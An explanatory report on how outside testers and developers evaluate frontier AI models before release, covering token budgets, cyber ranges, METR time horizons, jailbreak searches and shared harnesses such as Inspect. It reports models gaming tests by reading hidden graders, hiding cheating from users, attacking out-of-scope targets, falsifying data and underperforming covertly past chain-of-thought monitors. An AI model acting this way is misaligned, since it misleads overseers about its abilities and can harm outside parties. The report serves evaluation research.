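Here *g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if *g* is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve was flat if the model gained less than about 0.3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, 355 in all, so each success adds 0.28 points. Two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens were therefore enough to make a curve count as still rising.

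All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, which suggests that this budget did not exhaust their ability, but a larger one might add only a little. The 8% of tasks that models solved only above 10 million tokens gives a better idea of the size of the gain from larger budgets, although UK AISI cautioned that it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

Token budget had less effect on how models compared with one another in one later test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, matched two Chinese open-weight models with the closed models they most resembled. The closest matches were the same on 70 tasks at 2.5 million tokens as on all 96 tasks at 50 million. A modest budget may be enough to show where a new model stands among its rivals, even when the test badly understates what the model can do.

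### Finish rates on the 32-step range

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, so most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three it finished.

In May, UK AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer Mythos checkpoint had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The Mythos checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

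Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. The first section gave an upper bound for a model that never succeeds, and the same reasoning works for three successes. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the true rate *p* at which three or fewer successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σ (from *k* = 0 to 3) C(10, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) = 0.025

C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten attempts succeed. The solution, about 65%, is the upper limit. The lower limit, the rate at which three or more successes would be equally unlikely, is about 7%. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from 26% to 88%. These intervals account only for chance variation between repeated attempts on this one network. A model might do better or worse on another network of the same length.

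### Newer checkpoint or larger budget?

UK AISI ran the range with up to 100 million tokens in both months, so a larger budget can't explain the rise from three finishes in ten attempts to six. The newer checkpoint could explain it, as could chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance would split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, UK AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

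The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because the earlier checkpoint had never finished that range, but it is weak evidence by itself. Even if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten times, chance would produce a split of three to none in about a fifth of such comparisons. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. That is probably right here, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

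The effect of the budget is easier to establish, because the tester can compare each attempt with the same attempt cut off earlier. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, both Mythos checkpoints would have finished zero out of ten attempts, the same finish rate as Opus 4.6. Ten attempts at 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one at 100 million, but none of them would have finished this range.

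UK AISI found that the first checkpoint was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens, and expected it to keep improving with more. In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, which used five attempts per model, three of five models were also still improving at that budget. The other two had flattened, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at an early stage and the newer Mythos checkpoint was already close to the top.

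The test for flatness is stricter on the cyber range than on the narrow tasks. Five attempts at 32 steps make 160 steps, so one more step in one attempt adds 0.6 percentage points, twice the limit for a flat result. The newer checkpoint counted as flat, so none of its five attempts can have advanced after 50 million tokens. Any unfinished attempts were apparently stuck, and more tokens would probably not have helped them, though a fresh start might have.

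The first checkpoint's results were still improving when its budget ran out, so its finish rate of 3 out of 10 may understate its ability more than the newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10 does. With a budget of 200 million tokens, the gap might be smaller.

The curves for older models are less reliable beyond 10 million tokens. UK AISI ran Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times up to 10 million tokens, but only five times up to 100 million. A change in the average beyond 10 million can therefore partly reflect which attempts remain in the sample.

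### UK AISI on its earlier budgets

UK AISI has said that its smaller token budgets understate what recent models can do. In March it wrote that earlier horizon estimates at lower budgets would be too conservative. In May it said the same of results under its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold, and explained that it kept both so that it could compare models over time.

The institute thinks small budgets were reasonable for earlier models. Until November 2025, most models got stuck early, so a larger budget mainly added cost. US AISI similarly found that the October Sonnet would have lost less than 1% of its success rate on public hacking tasks with half as many messages. Budgets that were adequate for 2024 models became too small because later models could make use of larger ones.

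Testing every model with the same token cap makes progress look slower than it is, because the cap understates the ability of newer models more. At 2.5 million tokens, UK AISI had estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months.

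UK AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports how reliability and the hardest solvable task change with the budget. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model stops solving new tasks as the budget grows. Predicting the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones remains an open problem.

A larger token budget can also make a model look more capable than it is. An agent with more tokens has more time to find a shortcut that the task's author did not intend, and if the scorer accepts it, the shortcut counts as a success. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers would have to read the transcripts of late successes to find out how many are genuine.

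### Whose ability does a large budget measure?

McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both high and low token budgets matter. Results at high budgets indicate what a well-resourced group could achieve, and those at low budgets indicate what someone with less money could. A score at 100 million tokens may therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary user would achieve, since they might give up after a few failed tries.

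The prices weaken this objection. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a narrow task cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, AISI reported, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two downloadable models. A run with the other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19, but that model got less far than Sonnet 4.5. Many individuals could afford any of these. METR's 2024 rule of spending twice the cost of human labour would justify $4,000 per attempt for a 20-hour task at $100 an hour, about 47 times what UK AISI spent on an Opus run.

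Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. UK AISI did not publish the price of a Mythos Preview run. If a run cost $85, as with Opus, a 30% finish rate would mean about $280 per finish. The interval around that rate, from 7% to 65%, would put the cost per finish between about $130 and $1,300.

As the budget grows, the cost per success usually falls at first, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget. That suits someone who wants to know what an attack would cost, but it can miss the hardest tasks a model can do. Suppose that one of ten attempts at a task succeeds after 10 million tokens and a second after 50 million. A cap of 10 million uses 100 million tokens per success and a cap of 50 million uses 230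 million, so the rule favours the smaller cap. On another task where the only success comes at 50 million tokens, testers using the smaller cap would conclude that the model can't do it.

Testers have advantages over ordinary users besides money. UK AISI's software summarises the history and tells the agent whether it has succeeded, so the agent can keep trying after a failure. On one set of academic questions, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. The feedback is less artificial in cyber tests, because an agent that breaks into a system can often tell that it has succeeded. Ordinary users also face the safeguards on public models, and Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public.

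### Large budgets take time

A large token budget makes each attempt longer, and extra computing power can't make up for that. At one minute per action, the 1,000 actions that 100 million tokens would allow take almost 17 hours. That barely fits into one night on the testing schedule described earlier, and a fault that stops the agent near the end would take up another night. Ten such attempts use up to a billion tokens, as many as the 1,000-attempt suite in the first section's example, which took five days under a daily usage cap.

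Token budgets are still growing. UK AISI mentions MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which a model rebuilds existing software from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens in that test on work that would take a human engineer weeks. At the same pace, a single billion-token attempt would run nonstop for seven days, longer than the institute's entire testing period for Sonnet 4.5.

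## Developer and outside resources in the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol

Unlike outside testers, a developer does not have to fit long runs into an access window. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, it had the model search widely used software for security flaws in campaigns that lasted several days. Five outside groups also tested Sol: METR, Apollo, SecureBio, UK AISI and Irregular. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and METR's report describe much of the resources that OpenAI and the outside groups had.

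Sol is larger than the other two models in its family, Terra and Luna. OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as High or, one step up, Critical. It treated all three models as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and as below High in AI self-improvement, which covers the automation of AI research.

### What each side had

| | OpenAI's team | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of Sol | Checkpoints from different stages of training, a nearly final version that staff used in their work, the final model | METR: the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. SecureBio: two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version |
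| Tests | 18 capability evaluations in biology, cybersecurity and AI research | METR: one suite of software tasks. Irregular: three hacking suites. The others: their own sets |
| Software | Its own harnesses, including one that pursues many lines of research at once | Their own harnesses. METR also got a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold |
| Computing power | Several levels of reasoning effort, runs of several days, over 700,000 GPU hours of jailbreak search | No published token grants |
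| Other information | ChatGPT conversations, staff coding sessions | METR: raw chain of thought, benchmark scores, incident reports, questionnaire answers |
| Dates | None published | From 3 June for four companies that tested for jailbreaks. None published for the five groups above |

"Railfree" is OpenAI's word for a helpful-only model. The questionnaire answers updated an earlier set that OpenAI had given METR and served much the same purpose as the checklist for GPT-5.

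Some of OpenAI's 18 evaluations use material that no outsider has. In one, the model must diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. In another, it writes fast code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI also drew on outside expertise. Nineteen scientists with doctorates set the human baseline for one group of laboratory questions and 12 did so for another, and a survey of 20 independent experts informed the thresholds for protein and DNA design.

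OpenAI's stock of real conversations may be its biggest advantage over outside testers. To forecast how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary use, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. When it ran the same procedure on GPT-5.5 and compared the forecasts with that model's actual behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Sol very rarely reasoned in these conversations about being graded or monitored. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo declined to assess it. An outside tester would need a large collection of real conversations to avoid this problem in the same way.

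The published record suggests that outside testers were better equipped than OpenAI in one respect, since OpenAI names no helpful-only version among the models it used for its own capability tests of Sol. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gives only an upper limit on the score. The way refusals are counted can make a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's next flagship, scored 63% on the same questions with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with refusals counted as right. Testing a helpful-only version would have shown where in that range Astra's ability lay.

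Even with all this, OpenAI called its results for Sol a lower bound, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more capability. It said the same of its outside partners' tests.

Outside testers worked on a smaller scale. UK AISI ran Sol ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range, and the model finished it seven times. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts, but UK AISI reported three of ten in May. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time using OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 and 18% using UK AISI's. Ten more attempts with each model would have helped more than a longer testing window in determining whether Sol was better.

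### Jailbreaks found within hours

OpenAI put the most computing power into its search for universal jailbreaks. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, which would take a thousand A100s about 29 days. The best attack it found barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With all blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first, but it never succeeded after OpenAI strengthened them.

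UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Unlike real attackers, the institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of the policy, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, so an ordinary attacker would probably need much longer. Still, OpenAI's success rate of zero applies to one attack, and its huge automated search had not found, or had not closed off, the routes that UK AISI's staff took. Automated search is good at refining known types of attack, but people with good feedback may be better at thinking of new ones.

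OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Testers need time to attack the system after its last repair. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards for GPT-5.5, the previous model. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that this configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. Even a short window for UK AISI to test the final configuration would have helped.

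The four companies that also looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 had more than a month from 3 June, the longest testing period OpenAI published for this launch. The system card is dated 9 July but includes a correction dated 27 June, so OpenAI had probably published an earlier version by then, and some of the testing may have taken place after that. OpenAI said it had dealt with everything these companies found before launch. The companies had already worked with OpenAI on many earlier models.

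### METR's three time horizons

When METR began measuring Sol's time horizon on its usual task suite, it found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its simple standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to get a better score without solving the problem. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests used to grade it. On another, it accessed hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

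METR then had to decide what an attempt with cheating is worth, and the answer changed the result by a factor of more than 20. To see how a few attempts can do this, consider how METR turns successes into a time horizon. It fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the success rate, *t* is the number of hours a skilled person takes to do the task, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) hours.

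A hypothetical model makes 20 attempts at one-hour tasks and succeeds honestly in 18. In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in nine, fails in six and cheats in five. The table shows its time horizon under each way of scoring the five cheating attempts, next to METR's results for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Example: successes on 16-hour tasks | Example: time horizon | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval for Sol |
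|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 9 of 20 | 13 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 9 of 15 | 30 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 14 of 20 | 91 hours | over 270 hours | Not published |

In the example, five attempts out of 40 change the time horizon sevenfold. The effect is this large because all five are on the longest tasks, which determine how steeply the curve drops. With a flatter curve, the 50% point lies far beyond the longest task in the suite. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate by a factor of only 1.4.

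Each treatment also assumes something about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which can make the estimate too low. Counting it as success assumes the model could have solved the task, or that finding the loophole was as hard as solving it. Discarding the attempts assumes they would have gone like the rest, which is doubtful if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck.

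Discarding the attempts in which it detected cheating also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative. As a result, the interval around the 71-hour figure is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even 11.3 hours is not a firm minimum, because any cheating METR missed would count as an honest success.

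### What more time would have solved

METR could have fixed part of this with a longer window. Each loophole it found was a fault in a test environment, which a tester can correct before running the task again. But a model that can no longer read the hidden tests may look for another way around them, and the tester will discover this only in the next set of transcripts. Closing loopholes therefore takes successive rounds, as tuning does. Running more attempts would have helped less, because if a model cheats every time it tries a task, ten more attempts in the same environment will probably include few without cheating.

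METR also thought that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks could affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had noticed internally that Sol overstepped its instructions more often when the prompt stressed persistence. In a later experiment, UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The experiment involved a different model and a different kind of misbehaviour, but it gives METR a reason to try clearer instructions. METR would then have to retest older models with the new wording before comparing them with Sol.

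The upper end of the interval around METR's standard estimate is eight times the lower end. A few more weeks of testing would not have narrowed the interval much. As with GPT-5, narrowing it would take more and longer tasks, which METR can prepare before it receives a model.

METR also could not have determined, even with more time, whether Sol had learned to hide some of its misbehaviour. UK AISI, which had the full chain of thought, found that Sol often described a strategy as cheating in its reasoning and then played it down or left it out in its message to the user. UK AISI also saw Sol anticipate how someone might check its work and take more elaborate steps to avoid those checks than GPT-5.5 had. As with o3, access to the reasoning mattered more than the length of the testing window.

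### Scores from the developer

METR had no usable measurement of its own, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together persuaded it that Sol was not far ahead of existing models on software and research tasks.

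The trend comes from public data and METR's own past work, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI. But it shows only what a typical new model should be able to do, and a test before release is meant to find out whether this model is typical. The evidence about Sol itself therefore came largely from the scores OpenAI produced, and OpenAI wanted to release the model. METR did not report which scores it saw or whether it reran any of them. Outsiders can repeat some of OpenAI's tests, such as those built on public machine-learning competitions, but not those that use its private code or hardware.

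The conclusion may still be right. Undetected cheating in OpenAI's tests would have raised Sol's scores and made it look more dangerous. The errors to worry about are poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance, which would have lowered them. Apollo found that Sol's accuracy on a set of questions did not fall when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. But METR's report was no longer a separate check on OpenAI's figures for AI research, so if OpenAI had underestimated Sol there, METR would probably have done so too.

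OpenAI had placed Sol below High, the lower of its two thresholds, while METR ruled out only Critical, the higher one. METR's report therefore doesn't confirm that Sol fell short of High.

METR also argued that the cheating was, in one sense, a good sign. It was easy to see, and OpenAI had found it and told METR, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model and its policy of not training against the chain of thought. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* set Apollo's findings against this argument. Sol wrote in 16% of samples that it was in an alignment test, while a GPT-5.5 checkpoint had done so in 43%. Apollo could not tell whether Sol noticed tests less often or just wrote about them less. METR's argument is fairly strong for the misbehaviour that OpenAI found,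 but it gives little evidence about what a model could hide. METR acknowledged this, writing that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra, released in September, had fewer visible faults. OpenAI planted a vulnerable server near some extremely difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack it to get the answer. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol did so in 55% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought much better than Sol. When OpenAI told the models to fail a test on purpose and hide this, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers and nearly all of Sol's.

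OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. METR's search for sandbagging in GPT-5 relied on a monitor that read the model's reasoning. The same access to Astra's reasoning would give an outside tester much less assurance.

Apollo had three days to test, two of them with high-throughput access to a checkpoint with visible reasoning. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra through long tasks, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In its chapter on AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports only its own evaluations, whereas the chapter on Sol had included METR's.

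Apollo's work on Astra shows most clearly that a large number of attempts can't replace time. In one scenario, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It never did so in another 20,000 runs where the prompts explained the harm that false data would do, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate in those runs at about 0.015%. Apollo still thought that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Astra had remarked on being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort, and Apollo had no time to design a scenario that Astra would take for real.

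Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills on real software and devices. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34, or 15%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one example in which Astra exploited a new flaw in a widely used database system to run its own code on the server. The system card for Sol's launch reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges in the same suite, or 10%. Irregular changed the set of challenges between the two tests, which may explain the whole increase, but better elicitation, such as better tools or more attempts, could also have caused it.

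Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did. They gave Astra the source code of a browser, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as helpers, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. The work took 41 hours in total, more than half of the three days Apollo had for testing. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

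## Test suites and software prepared before the model arrives

Apollo could not design a convincing new scenario in its three days with Astra, but testers can do much of their other work months before a model arrives, including writing tasks, timing human experts on them, building the harness and drafting the report. They can then use the access window for work that needs the model. UK AISI published a similar plan in October 2024 and has since released much of its testing software.

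### Three tiers of testing

UK AISI divided its tests into three tiers. Cheap automated tests come first, and a concerning or surprising result leads to more intensive ones.

| Tier | What testers do | What triggers it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests in many areas | The start of the exercise | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some probing by experts | A relevant increase over the best earlier model in a dangerous field | One to two weeks |
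| 3, elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes a human uplift study | A large jump in ability, or concerning findings in tier 2 | Several weeks |

A human uplift study compares people who do a task with the model's help to people who use existing tools such as internet search.

The tiers run one after another, so if the automated tests take three working days and the standard tier takes five, the institute needs eight working days to follow up a surprising result. Its longest published window for a Claude model was eight calendar days, for Opus 4.5, which included at most six working days. The institute could start both tiers at once, but then it would use staff time on models that turn out not to need the standard tier.

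UK AISI also wanted to finish designing each test before it connected the model. Staff write down the background, methods, scoring rules and elicitation protocol. They also draft the report, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make, and have all of it reviewed and approved. They leave the final prompts and tool settings open because they can settle those only once they have the model. UK AISI compares this to preregistration, the practice of recording a study's design before collecting data. Setting the scoring rules in advance also prevents testers from choosing them after seeing the scores, which is a serious temptation when the treatment of cheating can change a result as much as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

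On the five-day schedule described earlier, a harness that connects within an hour could leave time for one more round of tuning on the first day, if a run on the development tasks takes only a few hours. If drafting the report in advance also cut checking and reporting from two days to one, the team would have time for four rounds instead of two.

### Testing a proxy

UK AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, one that is available earlier and similar enough to the model the developer will release. This would move most of the tuning out of the final window. The institute left open how to define similarity and how to validate the results.

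Testers could validate an earlier version used as a proxy by running the same tasks on it and on the final model once that arrives. If the proxy succeeds in half its attempts, a tester needs about 390 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the final model succeeds in 60%. The attempts can run in parallel overnight, so even the three working days UK AISI had with Opus 4.6 would be enough to connect the model, run the comparison and report the results.

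If the two versions differ, the tester has little time left to find out why. Conclusions from UK AISI's first checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have underestimated the second. Even if the averages match, results on one kind of task or a rare behaviour may have changed. If the proxy is an early checkpoint, the developer still has to hand it over weeks before the launch.

### One harness for many models

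UK AISI's harness is Inspect, which it made public in May 2024 and develops with Meridian Labs. According to the Inspect documentation, each test has a dataset of questions or challenges with their correct answers, a solver that produces the model's answer, and a scorer that marks it. The solver can be a single question to the model or a full agent with tools.

In one of Inspect's example hacking challenges, the dataset supplies a prompt, some files and the hidden flag. The solver is an agent that uses a command line inside an isolated container and may submit up to three answers. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in the answer. A tester can run the same challenge on another model by changing one option in the command that starts the run.

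Inspect can connect to more than 20 model providers. For a new one, someone has to write a connector. The central part of the connector, which AISI calls the generate method, translates Inspect's messages and tool descriptions into the format the model requires. Testers running ten suites on models from five developers would need up to 50 connections if each suite had its own software, but only five with a shared harness. Inspect also records every attempt in the same kind of log, so a team can reuse its software for reading transcripts. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

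These savings require work in advance. Apollo Research had built its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it before it spent three months trying out Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it expected that moving its existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs, and that it would have less control over design and might wait longer for features. It switched anyway because it didn't want to solve problems such as secure containers alone, and had found it painful to rewrite its tests for partners who used other software. Moving the tests would have been more disruptive during an access window.

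METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes Hawk, a platform METR built on top of Inspect to run many tests at once on rented servers. The user lists tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination. Testing two checkpoints with two scaffolds on 228 tasks requires 912 runs, before any repeated attempts. If a developer replaces a checkpoint during testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, staff can change the model's name in the file and resubmit it, but the runs take as long as before.

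After the runs, Hawk also stores results in a searchable database and lets staff correct scores or discard attempts while keeping a record of the changes. It restricts who may use each model, which matters for testers with access to unreleased models. Testers can also choose a container that can reach only the internet addresses they name. METR has published the code, and at least one government unit uses the platform, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026).

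In June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the whole system around a harness. AISI divides it into five layers:

- Evaluate covers the harness itself.
- Isolate covers the containers in which agents run untrusted code, matched to the risk of the test.
- Connect covers the link to model providers, where an organisation can log use and control costs.
- Run covers the researcher's machine, data and computing power.
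- Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

UK AISI wrote the Playbook for everyone from single researchers to organisations starting from scratch. The users AISI named at the launch had adopted parts of the system that were already public. Apollo and METR use Inspect, and other government institutions use Inspect and the isolation tools.

Even with its test suite and platform ready, METR can't test every model, and people still have to read the transcripts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures some public models late and skips others because its capacity is limited.

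### When the scaffold suits older models

A prepared scaffold is designed around the models its builders had at the time. For example, it might run only the first command in each reply and discard the rest. This works for a model that sends one command at a time, but a newer model that sends three will act as if all three had run, and then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. METR ran into problems of this general kind with o1-preview. The danger grows when several organisations use the same scaffold, because their results will agree and appear to confirm each other even though they share the same fault.

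In January 2026, METR moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect, and measured how much the switch affected the results. It enlarged its test suite at the same time, but it ran some models on both harnesses with each suite, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The table gives METR's 50% time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
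|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not reported | Not reported |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, and that the Vivaria scaffold for some reason suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the difference nearly vanished. Changing the tasks under Vivaria raised o3's horizon by 23%, and then changing the harness raised it by only 3%. METR attributed most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

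These results are reassuring about the switch but are weaker evidence about new models. METR wrote or tuned both setups, so any mistaken assumption they shared would have lowered both scores without creating a gap between them. METR had also had months to learn the quirks of the models in the comparison, while a model in pre-deployment testing is unfamiliar.

A second scaffold, built by other people, is a better check. Inspect SWE, an add-on that AISI lists among Inspect's extensions, lets testers run the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI inside Inspect, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer's own agent doesn't always do better, since METR's scaffold seemed to beat Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Testers can run the two scaffolds side by side, so the check uses more tokens and reading time but doesn't lengthen the runs. A large gap in either direction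 would show that the scaffold matters for this model.

### When the tasks are too easy

Suites also go out of date as models learn to do everything in them, which makes further improvement harder to detect. For example, suppose a new model has twice its predecessor's odds of success on a suite of 228 tasks, each attempted once. If the predecessor succeeded 50% of the time, the new model succeeds 67% of the time, a difference of 3.7 standard errors, which a tester would almost certainly notice. If the predecessor succeeded 96% of the time, the new model succeeds 98% of the time, a difference of 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

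To keep ahead of the models, METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, which narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. GPT-5's estimated time horizon also rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

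Nearly all the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But replacing part of the suite changed the estimate for GPT-5, with no change to the model itself, by about as much as the margin METR had relied on before the model's release.

With METR's new tasks, the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023 and kept their old estimates.

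The extra tasks were useful only briefly. METR warned in January that the latest models could already do most of the enlarged suite, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "now nearly saturated". A third version followed in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such a task will not saturate soon, but staff have to mark it by hand. With a pre-release model, they would have to do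 so during the access window, which would use up some of the time saved by preparing the tasks in advance.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes. A model that gets past three-minute tasks therefore soon manages half-hour ones, whereas the step from 30 minutes to five hours, also a factor of ten, is much harder. If METR added more tasks in the two-to-30-minute range before a model arrives, they would do little to separate models.

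In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any one model's horizon, the figure usually given in a pre-deployment report. As of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. Hiring people to attempt the rest takes months and money but doesn't require access to an unreleased model.

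### When the scorer accepts cheating

The scorer in Inspect's hacking example passes any answer that contains the flag, even if the agent found the flag in a file left in the container instead of breaking into the target. If a task's developer overlooks such a file, it has no effect until a model is capable or persistent enough to find it, and then it raises that model's score. METR changed or removed 68 of its 170 old tasks in January, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

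Long tasks may be the worst affected. METR found that agents had cheated in several apparently successful runs of its longest tasks in early 2026. Those runs have the largest effect on a strong model's estimated time horizon.

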